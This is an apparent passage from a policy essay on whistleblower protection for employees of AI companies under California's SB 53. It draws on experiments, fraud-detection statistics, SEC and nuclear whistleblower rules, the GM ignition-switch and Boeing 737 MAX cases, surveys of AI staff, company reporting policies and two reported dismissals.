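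In an earlier version, *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (2014), Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest that an authority should first get witnesses to complain and only then step up enforcement, while taking care that its interventions reveal no more than before. For a new AI law, that would favour starting with routine inspections and modest responses, but a regulator who hears of an imminent catastrophe can hardly respond modestly.

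More witnesses do not always produce better information. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) models a court that adds up accusations to decide whether someone committed at least one offence, without specifying which. If witnesses fear retaliation and the punishment is severe, their reports can become almost worthless as evidence. This finding concerns someone who may have committed several offences. It is less worrying when eight engineers have seen the same test result, because an investigator can ask to see that result.

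### An experiment with employers, employees and prosecutors

Field studies rarely show how much misconduct went undetected, but laboratory experiments can, because the experimenters record everything. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*, ran one at the University of Hamburg with 648 people, nearly all students, although their counts for the separate versions of the experiment add up to 656. Each person took part in one version, played 30 rounds and earned about €21.

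In each round the computer put people in groups of four: an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a bystander who made no decisions. An employer who misbehaved gained 50 points, and the bystander lost 70, or 50 if the prosecutor detected the misbehavior. The employee always knew whether the employer had misbehaved, and decided whether to report. The prosecutor knew only whether the employee had made a report. An investigation always revealed the truth, and an employer caught misbehaving was fined 60 points.

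Finally, the employer could dismiss the employee, who then earned nothing instead of a wage of 40. Half of the employees were less productive than a replacement, so their employers had a reason to dismiss them anyway. The instructions called the employer's options "circle" and "triangle", and told everyone that a fictitious law prohibited triangle because it harmed the bystander.

The versions differed in when they protected an employee from dismissal. *Whistle-Blower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2017), an earlier paper on the experiment, calls the two main approaches belief-based and fact-based. Under the belief-based rule, any report protected the employee, on the assumption that a court would always find the employee's belief reasonable. Under the fact-based rule, a report protected the employee only if the prosecutor investigated and found misbehaviour.

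| | No protection | Belief-based | Fact-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less productive employees who reported real misbehaviour | 76% | 97% | 92% |
| More productive employees who reported real misbehaviour | 64% | 89% | 80% |
| Less productive employees who made a false report when there was none | 23% | 81% | 19% |
| More productive employees who made a false report when there was none | 14% | 38% | 5% |
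| Reports that were true | 71% | 58% | 76% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% | 79% |

Both rules increased the number of true reports. The belief-based rule also led to many more false ones, mostly from employees who would otherwise have lost their jobs. Results were similar in a version that protected employees as soon as their report led to an investigation, whatever the outcome.

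More reporting did not lead to more detection. Without protection, 29% of misbehaviour went undetected. Under the belief-based rule, 38% did, because prosecutors ignored about a third of the reports. Employers did not behave better either. Those with a less productive employee misbehaved 38% of the time without protection and 39% with it. Those with a more productive employee misbehaved 42% of the time without protection and 56% with it, but this difference was not statistically significant.

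The prosecutors' payoffs explain much of this. Compared with doing nothing, a prosecutor lost 20 points by investigating an innocent employer and gained 10 by investigating a guilty one. A prosecutor who cared only about points should therefore investigate only if at least two thirds of reports were true. Without protection, 71% were true, but under the belief-based rule only 58% were. Many prosecutors investigated anyway, perhaps out of concern for the bystander. In a separate test, about a fifth of the participants gave away half of a sum of money. The 2017 paper estimates that under the belief-based rule such people were 27 percentage points more likely to investigate a report than people who gave nothing.

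But false reports cannot be the whole explanation. Under the fact-based rule, reports were more reliable than without protection, yet prosecutors investigated fewer of them. Mechtenberg and colleagues suggest that prosecutors may underrate reports from people the law protects. If real officials do the same, the agency that reads the reports may need more money and training when a law brings in more of them.

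The results also depended on the job market. In two further versions, a replacement was no more productive than the less productive employees, so employers had less reason to dismiss anyone. Belief-based protection then roughly doubled true reports, from 48% to 95% among less productive employees and from 52% to 92% among the others. Employers with less productive employees misbehaved 32% of the time instead of 50%. False reports still rose, from about 5% to 61% among less productive employees and 48% among the others.

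The 2017 paper concluded that fact-based protection worked better. The 2020 paper cautions that its fact-based version is not a policy recommendation, because establishing the facts of a real case can take years. It cites the case of a German geriatric nurse who had truthfully reported her employer. Several German courts refused to reverse her dismissal before the European Court of Human Rights ruled in her favour.

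A fact-based rule would work especially badly for AI dangers. The employees in Hamburg were reporting something that had already happened, and an investigation could confirm it at once. If an engineer warns that a model might help someone make a biological weapon, an investigation can confirm her test results but not that an attack will happen. Under a strict fact-based rule, she might not be protected until after an attack.

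### Cooperation after a report

In *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection*, Wallmeier and Promann (2025) tested whether protection damages working relationships. A manager could embezzle money at the expense of a third party, and an employee who saw this could trigger an investigation. The two then played a trust game, in which one player can make both better off by trusting the other but loses if the other takes advantage. Some versions of the experiment gave the whistleblower immunity or anonymity.

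In an earlier draft of the paper, Wallmeier (2023) concluded that protection could deter wrongdoing but could also harm cooperation in some circumstances. This matters for a safety team, which relies on colleagues for information. If a law protects only covered employees, any distrust would probably fall mainly on them, and a manager might leave them out of a meeting without meaning to hide anything. Under a broader law, a manager would have less reason to single them out.

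Neither experiment tests a rule that protects only specialists. Each has a single employee who always sees what the employer did, so the employer cannot choose an unprotected witness. A direct test would need at least two employees, only one of them protected, and an employer who decides which of them sees the evidence. It would also need to give the employer a reason to inform the protected employee, such as a chance to repair the damage. Otherwise it would exaggerate the employer's incentive to conceal evidence from that employee.

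### Would broad protection bring too many false reports?

The Hamburg experiment gives some support to the fear that broad protection would invite false reports, because some employees will make things up to keep their jobs if protection is easy to get. Mechtenberg and colleagues quote a similar complaint from a 1996 study of New York City's administration. They also note that the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration dismissed 56% of the 27,921 whistleblower cases it decided between 2006 and 2016. But the agency was deciding complaints of retaliation, so a dismissal did not mean that the worker's original report was false.

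The problem could be worse in real life than in the laboratory, because employers misbehaved in nearly half the experiment's rounds and serious dangers are presumably much rarer. If a danger existed in 5% of cases and employees reported at the Hamburg rates, averaged over the two kinds of employee, about 17% of reports would be true without protection and about 8% under the belief-based rule.

Even so, those reports might be worth checking. By the reasoning that applied to the prosecutors, an 8% chance justifies an investigation if the harm it could prevent is more than about 13 times the cost of investigating. The harm from a catastrophe that could kill hundreds of people is far above that threshold. Capacity is the harder problem, because an agency with enough staff for ten investigations a year cannot check 130 reports and might miss the ten that are true.

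There is good reason to expect fewer false reports under SB 53 than in the Hamburg experiment, where lying carried no penalty and a report gave complete protection from dismissal. Under SB 53, an employee needs reasonable cause, and a company can still dismiss a poor performer if it has strong evidence that it would have done so anyway. Mechtenberg and colleagues also expect fewer false reports in real workplaces, where a false report can damage a person's career and friendships.

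In California, any employee who wants to invent a report to save their job can already claim that the company broke the law. Letting all employees also report lawful dangers would give a dishonest employee another false claim to make, but not much more protection than they could already seek.

The risk of honest mistakes is a more serious objection to protecting non-specialists, and the experiments provide little evidence about it. The Hamburg employees always knew the truth, so every false report was deliberate. An engineer who misreads a biology result believes her own report, and the reasonable cause standard may well protect her. Her mistake would do far less harm if she took the result to a biologist on the safety team than to the Attorney General's office, which is another reason to protect any employee who reports a danger to the safety team.

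## What other industries show

The employees in the Hamburg experiment always knew what their employer had done, but in a real company somebody has to find out first. Nobody has good statistics on who first notices technical dangers inside companies, but researchers have studied who discovers fraud. The securities and nuclear industries have decades of experience with rules for specialists. Two well-documented disasters in car and aircraft manufacturing show how a warning can fail to reach the people who review safety.

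### Who discovers fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied American companies with at least $750 million in assets. They began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004. They dropped foreign and smaller companies, cases that judges had dismissed, and cases that settled for less than $3 million, which were probably frivolous. That left 216 alleged frauds, nearly all of which were settled without any admission of guilt.

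For each case, Dyck and colleagues read about 800 news articles to work out who first brought the fraud to light. The press had sometimes credited someone else. Sherron Watkins became famous as the Enron whistleblower, but Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, because its reporting had started the scandal before she came forward.

In about 30% of the cases the company itself revealed the problem, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Someone else exposed the other 152. Employees exposed 17% of those, more than any other group. Auditors exposed about 10% and the SEC 7%, although finding fraud is much closer to their job. The true share for employees may be higher, because a journalist credited with discovering a fraud may have had a secret tip from someone inside.

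Dyck and colleagues think employees do well at exposing fraud because they come across the evidence in their normal work, while an outside investor has to look for it. Access to inside information raised a group's chance of exposing a fraud by about 15 percentage points. The effect disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to larger frauds, perhaps because outsiders will spend more on investigating them.

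Money also mattered. People who expose fraud against the federal government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. In healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The successful claimants in the sample collected an average of $46.7 million each.

Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which gave employees of listed companies new protection in 2002, had any effect. Of the employees who gave their names, 82% said that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed because they blew the whistle. The sample ends in 2004, though, so the law had little time to work, and the Department of Labor was then dismissing most of the claims workers brought under it. *A Public Calling for Private Employees*, an article in the Virginia Law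 Review, points out that whistleblowers fare better in the few areas where protection is strong.

A second source, *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers far more cases but a different kind of fraud. ACFE, a professional body for investigators, surveys its members every two years. In the summer of 2025, it asked each of them to describe the largest case they had recently finished investigating. It received 10,276 responses, of which 2,402 were usable, from 143 countries and territories.

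Tips led to the discovery of 43% of these frauds, internal audit 15% and management review 13%. Employees provided 55% of the tips, which suggests that their tips uncovered about 24% of the frauds (55% of 43%). Another 14% of the tips were anonymous, and some of those presumably came from employees too. When whistleblowers did not use a hotline or another formal channel, they most often told their direct supervisor.

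### Where the 40% figure comes from

Supporters of whistleblower laws often quote an older pair of numbers. In their guide for legislators, Ganz and Koch write that whistleblower protections uncover 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with only 16.5% for internal audits. They cite a law journal that attributed nearly 40% of detections to employees' tips and took the numbers from a 2017 newspaper article.

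The numbers match those in ACFE's *Report to the Nations on Occupational Fraud and Abuse* (2016), where tips uncovered 39.1% of frauds and internal audit 16.5%. But these tips came from anyone, including customers, suppliers and competitors. Employees provided only 51.5% of them, so employee tips uncovered about 20% of the frauds, slightly more than internal audit did.

The numbers also don't measure what legal protection achieves. The survey covered many countries with very different laws, and it did not ask whether the people who gave tips had any protection or would have kept quiet without it. Its closest evidence is that tips uncovered 47.3% of frauds in organisations with a reporting hotline and 28.2% in those without one. Organisations that set up hotlines may also be better at following up tips, so the hotline may not explain the whole difference.

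### Why fraud is an imperfect guide to danger

In all of ACFE's cases, somebody had cheated the organisation they worked for, so its managers usually wanted to know. A manager has every reason to thank someone who reports a cashier for stealing, but may feel differently about an engineer who says that next month's product is dangerous. The frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied are closer to the engineer's case, because the company itself was usually the suspect.

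Both studies also leave out frauds that nobody discovered. If employees are good at spotting some kinds of fraud and bad at others, the second kind will be missing from the statistics, and employees will look better at detecting fraud than they are. Dyck and colleagues point out that their data also exclude frauds that companies stopped before the public heard of them, which may be the ones that internal specialists are best at catching.

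A fraud also involves at least one person who knows what is going on, whereas a technical danger may go unnoticed if different teams each hold only part of the evidence.

The share of frauds each group uncovers also depends on its size. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom ten are internal auditors. If the other 990 uncover 24% of its frauds and the ten auditors 15%, each auditor is about 60 times as likely as a colleague to uncover one. That supports the view that specialists are the best judges of what they see, but if the company ignored everyone else, it would lose more discoveries than the auditors make.

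In one respect, the fraud figures probably understate how much employees' tips matter in AI. Customers and suppliers provided roughly a third of the tips in the 2026 survey, because they noticed missing money or goods. Before an AI company releases a model, only its staff and the few outsiders it lets test the model can notice a dangerous ability.

### Compliance officers and SEC rewards

The SEC pays people who report breaches of securities law. A whistleblower whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million may receive 10% to 30% of the money collected, according to *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a note by the law firm Debevoise. By mid-2025 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, according to Bullock and Arnold, although it paid only $60 million in the 2025 financial year.

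Since 2011, the SEC's rules have generally denied these awards to employees whose main duties are compliance or internal audit, if they learned of the misconduct through that work. The rules also generally exclude outside firms that a company hires to do these jobs, and directors and officers who learn of misconduct from other people or through the company's own procedures for finding it. The SEC wanted these people to use what they learn to fix problems inside the company rather than to profit from it.

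The exclusion has three exceptions. A compliance officer can receive an award if she reasonably believes that:

- the SEC needs the information to prevent conduct likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors;
- the company is doing something that will impede an investigation.

She also qualifies, whatever she believes, once 120 days have passed since she told her supervisor or a suitable senior person, or since she learned of the misconduct in circumstances suggesting that they already knew. In 2014 the SEC made its first award to someone in this group, paying more than $300,000. The employee had told a supervisor and others inside the company, and went to the SEC after 120 days without action.

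The SEC's whistleblower rules are close to the reverse of SB 53. The California law protects specialists who report a danger that breaks no law, but not their colleagues. Under the SEC's rules, specialists usually have to wait before claiming a reward, while their colleagues don't. For example, a salesman who notices fake orders can claim a reward at once, but an auditor who reviews the same orders usually has to give the company a chance to act first.

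The SEC, however, restricts rewards, while SB 53 restricts protection against retaliation. A compliance officer who reports to the SEC is still legally protected even if she can never collect an award. An ordinary employee who reports without protection may lose her job, whereas missing out on a reward would leave her no worse off than before.

If a compliance officer could earn $3 million from a $10 million penalty, managers would have good reason to tell her as little as possible. The SEC's waiting period reduces that danger while still letting her report. But four months would be far too long for a warning about an AI model due for release in three weeks, and the exception for urgent cases covers harm to money and property, not to people. A similar rule for AI would need an exception for imminent danger to the public.

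### Nuclear inspectors who did their jobs

Since 1978, US federal law has protected employees of nuclear plants and their contractors, whatever their jobs, from retaliation for helping to enforce nuclear safety law. But the original wording referred mainly to taking part in official proceedings and did not mention workers who simply told their boss about a fault.

That omission most hurt specialists such as quality inspectors, who spend the day telling their employer about faults and rarely have reason to call the government. In *Mackowiak v. University Nuclear Systems* (1984), an inspector at a nuclear plant in Washington State had lost his job with a contractor after raising safety and quality problems. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that the law protected him when he raised these problems with his employer. It reasoned that federal safety rules depend on inspectors, who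 cannot enforce the rules properly if a contractor can dismiss them for finding problems.

The Fifth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion the same year. Brown & Root, a construction company, had dismissed Charles Atchison, a quality inspector at the Comanche Peak plant in Texas, after he filed reports on faults. The court held in *Brown & Root v. Donovan* that the law covered only employees who had contacted a government body. Atchison had reported to his employer, as his job required, so he had no claim.

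Strictly, the two courts disagreed about internal reports, not duty speech, but for an inspector the two are nearly the same. Under the Texas rule, an inspector who followed the normal procedure had less protection than one who skipped it and went straight to the government, which most employers would strongly want to discourage.

In 1992 Congress expressly protected employees who tell their employer about an alleged violation. For the eight years before that, an inspector's protection had depended on where the plant was. SB 53 avoids that dispute over internal reports by naming internal recipients, but it doesn't mention reports that are part of an employee's job, which leaves room for a narrower dispute over whether those are protected.

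Nuclear law relies on duties placed on companies and their leaders, as well as on employees brave enough to speak up. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a plant to give its quality staff direct access to senior management and enough authority and independence to identify problems. Directors and responsible officers must tell the commission about a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard. If a manager hides a serious defect from the inspectors, somebody has probably broken a rule, and any employee can report it. An AI company in California has much more freedom to decide what its safety staff see.

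### General Motors and the ignition switch

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small General Motors (GM) cars turned too easily. A knock from the driver's knee or the weight of a key ring could move it out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. GM began to recall the cars in February 2014, about ten years after it first heard complaints of stalling. GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

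GM's board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the company had taken so long to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch. His report of May 2014 describes a company in which many people each knew part of the answer. Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer responsible for the switch, had approved it in 2002 although it was weaker than GM's own specification required. Other engineers knew by 2005 that the cars stalled, but they classed this as an inconvenience to customers and rejected several repairs as too expensive. They did not realise that the airbags would not deploy when the switch was in the "accessory" position. A separate group investigated crashes in which the airbags had failed, without knowing about the switch.

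A Wisconsin state trooper made the connection in 2007 while investigating a fatal crash. GM had his report in its files, but the engineers looking for the cause did not use it.

DeGiorgio made the search harder by approving a stronger switch in 2006 but keeping the old part number, so nobody could tell from the records that the part had changed. Investigators later noticed that the airbag failures stopped with the newer cars but could not see why. In 2013 an engineer working for the family of a woman who had died in a Cobalt took apart an old switch and a new one and found the difference.

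Valukas found no decision by GM to hide the defect from its safety investigators, and he mostly describes confusion and a lack of urgency. DeGiorgio told nobody about the new switch and later said that he did not remember approving it. GM's later conduct looks worse. In a 2015 settlement with federal prosecutors, GM admitted that it had failed to disclose the defect to its regulator from the spring of 2012 until February 2014, and paid $900 million.

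Wider protection would probably have helped a little in 2005. Steven Oakley, who drafted a notice to dealers about the stalling, told Valukas's team that he had been reluctant to push hard on safety because he believed his predecessor had lost the job for doing so. The predecessor, Courtland Kelley, had sued GM under Michigan's whistleblower law in 2003 and lost. That law protects reports to a public body, not warnings to a manager, and Congress did not pass protection for car workers who report safety defects until 2012. A law that covered internal warnings of danger might have made Oakley bolder, and someone might then have asked sooner which other systems failed when the engine stalled.

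Whistleblower protection could not have supplied the missing connection, though. The engineers who knew about the stalling thought it was a nuisance, and people do not report a nuisance to the government, however well the law protects them. Protection would have mattered more from 2012, when some employees understood the danger and the company still delayed.

The case shows why AI companies should not look only for wrongdoers. For years nobody put the facts together, mainly because different departments held them and no one was required to combine them.

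### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing's failure to pass on information was more deliberate. The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated it was pointing too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings made it push two aircraft into dives that the pilots could not recover from, and 346 people died.

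The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published its investigation, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, in September 2020. It found that Boeing had known since 2012 that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator when MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, activated without cause. The pilot had called the result catastrophic. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared the test result with the FAA.

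Boeing had a strong commercial reason to avoid discussing MCAS. It wanted pilots of older 737s to fly the MAX without simulator training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed that training. Notes of a 2013 meeting record a concern that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and training. The participants recommended describing it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system.

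In 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful and extended it to low speeds. The company's chief technical pilot had already obtained the FAA's agreement to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a January 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived an FAA group about the extension. That group decided what training pilots needed. In 2022 a jury acquitted the chief technical pilot, the only person prosecutors put on trial.

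Boeing withheld information from regulators, airlines and pilots, not from an internal safety team. So the case shows that staff will withhold evidence from safety reviewers when a launch depends on doing so, but not that they will do the same to colleagues.

The Boeing case also shows the limits of relying on specialists, even when they have the evidence. The FAA had delegated much of its certification work to authorised representatives, Boeing employees who acted on the agency's behalf. They were the company's nearest equivalent to SB 53's covered employees. Some of them knew about the slow simulator test, and the committee found no sign that any had told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. An engineer outside this small group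 might have felt less pressure or been more willing to resist it, and a broader law is more likely to cover such a person.

A 2000 law protected employees of airlines and their contractors who reported breaches of aviation safety rules, but at the time it did not clearly cover aircraft manufacturers such as Boeing. If it had, an engineer who knew about the simulator test might have been more willing to call the FAA.

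She would still have had to realise that the FAA's training group did not know MCAS now worked at low speeds. According to the 2021 settlement, Boeing had told other FAA staff, who judged whether the aircraft was fit to fly. An engineer who had seen that exchange would reasonably have assumed that the training group knew too. An engineer at an AI company could similarly see one member of the safety team receive a test result and assume that the whole team has it.

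In December 2020, Congress extended whistleblower protection to employees of aircraft manufacturers and required manufacturers to give the FAA details of any system that can alter an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. The disclosure requirement addresses the MCAS problem more directly, because it does not depend on an employee guessing what the regulator has not been told. Whistleblower protection still matters if a manufacturer ignores that requirement, because an employee who knows of the omission can then report a breach of law.

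## What is known from inside AI companies

The investigators of General Motors and Boeing could read the companies' internal records, but most of what outsiders know about AI companies comes from small surveys, the companies' descriptions of their own rules, and disputes in which each side has reasons to describe events in its own favor.

### What staff told the AI Whistleblower Initiative

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) asked people who work at frontier AI companies how confident they were that their concerns would be "understood and acted upon by the government". Ganz and Koch report in their article on SB 53 that every respondent was either "Not Confident At All" or "Not Very Confident", but they do not say how many people answered.

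Koch, who founded AIWI, described the survey in a 2025 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*. AIWI made a separate link for each company and spread the links through its own network, then added a public call for responses. It collected no names or contact details. The survey was still open when he spoke, so the results may have shifted since. He gave several others:

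- about half of respondents had little confidence in their own ability to judge a risk;
- more than 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers;
- 55% worked at a company that claims to have a whistleblowing policy, but did not know that it existed;
- the vast majority had received no training on such a policy.

Koch said AIWI had spoken to 170 governance researchers "and some insiders as well", correcting the host, who had said it had talked to a hundred insiders.

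AIWI's survey may not represent staff as a whole, because people chose for themselves whether to answer a whistleblower group's questions. If AIWI had chosen ten people at random and all ten had given the same answer, that would be good evidence that at least about three quarters of staff felt the same way. But suppose that 60% of staff have no confidence in the government, and that they are five times as likely as their colleagues to respond. Then 88% of respondents would lack confidence, and in a group of ten respondents, all ten would lack confidence more than a quarter of the time. The bias could also run the other way, since the most frightened employees may avoid a survey about whistleblowing.

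The answer about government is easy to believe anyway. American AI staff had no regulator with clear authority over catastrophic risks, so there was little for them to have confidence in. Reports can achieve more where an agency has the power to act. One technology whistleblower in AIWI's collection of cases made safety reports to American regulators that contributed to a recall of 2 million vehicles.

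Half of respondents doubted their own judgement, which is the more troubling result for SB 53 because employees have to decide whether a danger is catastrophic before relying on the Act. One respondent, in Koch's paraphrase, found it hard to tell appropriate concerns from inappropriate ones and saw a risk of turning a minor issue into a major crisis. The published results do not separate safety staff from other respondents, so it is unclear whether safety staff were more confident.

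Other surveys add little so far. Gantt mentions an anonymous one from 2024 in which many employees of DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic expressed worry about their employers' approach to AI, but gives no numbers. AIWI has since opened a second survey, designed with Coventry University, to employees of six companies. It includes trivial questions that only an insider could answer, and AIWI will remove contradictory responses. These checks should keep out impostors, though they cannot make the sample representative. The invitation promises "no metadata collection" but then says AIWI monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, which might worry employees who notice the contradiction. The survey's themes include barriers to speaking up and how staff evaluate concerns, but not whether test results reach the safety team.

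### What the companies say their staff may report

Most concerns will reach the company before they reach anyone else. AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* cites SEC programme data showing that about three quarters of the people who received SEC whistleblower awards had first tried to raise the matter internally. AIWI found the same pattern in most of its own cases, where people usually went outside the company only after raising the matter internally had failed. So a company's own rules may matter to the engineer with the biology results before any statute does.

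Four of the companies described their rules in answers to a questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety (*Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, 2025). The institute published no answers from Meta.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the policy public in November 2025? | Yes | No | Code of conduct only | No |
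| Breaches of law | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Breaches of the company's AI safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Credible safety concerns that may break no policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pressure to suppress safety concerns | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Misleading outsiders about what its AI can do | No | Yes | Yes | No |

According to these answers, the engineer could report her results internally at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind even if the danger broke no law. The questionnaire listed "current employees" as a single category, so it could not show whether a company lets only safety staff report such dangers, but none of the companies mentioned such a restriction. All the published answers about who is protected also include contractors, whom SB 53 does not cover.

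An xAI employee would have to find a breach of law to report under the company's policy. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI did not count xAI as a large frontier developer, so SB 53 did not then oblige it to follow a safety framework. An employee who saw xAI ignore its published safety promises might therefore have had nothing to report under the policy or SB 53, unless the company had also made a false statement about catastrophic risk.

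A company's policy also protects employees much less than a statute does. In a comment under its campaign post, AIWI said that an employee who reports a breach of a company's safety policy can sue over retaliation only if the whistleblowing policy covers such reports and gives staff rights they can enforce individually. SB 53 has since fixed this for reports that a large developer broke its own framework, but not for reports of a danger that violates no company commitment. If OpenAI dismissed the engineer for using its channel, it would be violating its own policy, but she might still have no legal claim.

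Three companies say they accept these reports, which weakens the case against protecting such reports by law. The industry worried about trade secrets and bad publicity, but a report to a colleague discloses nothing to outsiders. A law that protected any employee who reported a danger internally would mostly require these companies to do what they say they already do.

The answers differ more on how the channels work. All four companies said that the people who run their channels can investigate senior management and hire outside experts without asking permission. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also said that they broadly protect staff who report outside the company when the internal route fails. The questionnaire included reports to accredited journalists in this category, but OpenAI's explanatory note mentions only government agencies that enforce laws or regulations. xAI said it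 protects reports to a competent regulator. Only one of the answers lists "exclusion from meetings or information" among the forms of retaliation that the policy expressly forbids. This protection matters for safety staff because a manager can avoid hearing a researcher's concerns by not inviting her to meetings.

These are the companies' own descriptions, and outsiders can check few of them. When AIWI began its campaign in the summer of 2025, only one of the six companies it followed published its policy. The other five, including Meta, had disclosed only that a policy existed, according to the ratings in AIWI's *AI Companies*. Late that year, Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that Anthropic was about to publish its policy. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not respond to Transformer's questions. One AI company, which Koch declined to name, had sent AIWI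 a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign.

Transformer criticized OpenAI's published whistleblowing policy for offering few specific guarantees and for sending reports through the company's legal team, which would also have to defend it if the whistleblower sued.

Some staff have doubts about internal whistleblowing procedures. One respondent told AIWI that even asking about the procedures felt uncomfortable, and another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using official channels, more than outright dismissal. At least one former insider said that managers were automatically told when someone took the training on internal whistleblowing. If that is right, the training itself could put people off.

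### Two dismissals

In early January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president of product policy, after a leave of absence. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotica. OpenAI told her the dismissal was related to sexual discrimination against a male colleague, according to The Currency's *OpenAI executive who opposed adult mode fired for sexual discrimination*. She told the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, that "the allegation that I discriminated against anyone is absolutely false," according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*.

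Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI dismissed an employee within weeks of her objecting to a launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to what she had raised. The public facts do not settle which account is right. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the near impossibility of proving retaliation itself sends a message to everyone still at the company.

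SB 53 would probably not have helped her even if her objections were the real reason. She was a senior executive whose work concerned safety, but a chatbot that produces erotica is not a catastrophic risk as the Act defines it. Section 1102.5 would have covered her if she had reasonable cause to believe that the launch broke a law, perhaps one that protects children. The timing could then have helped her too. In their guide, Ganz and Koch recommend that courts presume retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, a rule they take from an earlier California law, SB 497.

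The other dispute is closer to the worked case of the engineer. *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* (Berg, 2026) reports that Devin Kim sued xAI in a California state court on 9 June 2026. Kim was an early engineer at xAI and led work on research tools for post-training, the stage at which a company shapes how a trained model behaves. According to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*, he says he repeatedly warned executives about releasing the company's chatbot, Grok, without proper safeguards. He claims he told them that doing so "virtually guaranteed" that Grok would commit unlawful acts, promote discrimination and share instructions for weapons of mass destruction.

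Kim's complaint alleges that Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder and Kim's supervisor, ignored Elon Musk's instructions to set up proper safety processes and tried to avoid an audit required under European rules by misrepresenting a model's metrics. In mid-September 2025, Kim had scheduled a presentation of his safety findings to the team, but he says Ba dismissed him before he could give it. Neither xAI nor its parent company SpaceX had commented formally when Financial Express reported the suit, and no court has tested Kim's claims.

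Kim was dismissed about two weeks before Newsom signed SB 53, and his lawyers rely on California's general whistleblower laws. That may explain why the complaint stresses unlawful acts and discrimination. Had SB 53 applied, his warning about weapons might have concerned a catastrophic risk, but he would have had to persuade a court that his job leading work on research tools included responsibility for assessing or addressing that risk. The alleged misrepresentation to avoid an audit would have been easier to use because it would be a breach of law whatever his role in the company, although section 1102.5 refers to state, federal and local rules and might not cover a European one.

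A former Google employee had a similar problem, Koch told The Cognitive Revolution. The employee complained internally about research misconduct and lost the job, but one of the emails happened to use the word "fraud", which gave the employee a basis for a whistleblower claim. Google failed to get the case dismissed and eventually settled, which is not an admission of wrongdoing.

Ganz and Koch cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. An engineer who leaves before the equity vests could give up more than $240,000 for each year of work, and employees on work visas may also lose the right to stay in the country.

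### What reaches the safety team

Accounts of secrecy inside AI companies are easy to find, but they contain little about safety teams. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, recalled an interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a very open culture with a need-to-know rule for key matters. Labenz also recalled a post by a software entrepreneur who had left OpenAI. The entrepreneur often couldn't tell the person next to him what he was working on, though he thought people there cared about safety. Both accounts are second-hand, and neither includes the safety team among those denied information. A company has good reasons to hide its methods from spies and competitors, and it could restrict access for everyone else while letting the safety team see everything.

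Labenz tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release and came to think that the testing project was too small and the early safety measures ineffective. He raised this with the company's board, and he says OpenAI then dismissed him from the project for doing so. Labenz now donates to AIWI, so he is not a neutral witness. He complained that OpenAI was not looking hard enough for dangers, not that it hid dangers from the people looking for them.

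Outside testers have since gained better access. Labenz thought that by 2025 at least two evaluation organisations, METR and Apollo, could read an OpenAI model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. They could not do this for some earlier models. But Koch thought it was unclear whether such testers could use the companies' internal whistleblowing channels. OpenAI could also refuse to let them test its next model.

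Koch said he knew of at least one frontier company where monitoring was broken for three to four weeks after a major release. If so, the safety team may never have seen evidence of users misusing the model, because nobody was collecting it, even though the failure involved no secrecy. Whistleblower protection can do little about evidence that nobody has seen, though it can help someone who notices the broken monitoring to report it.

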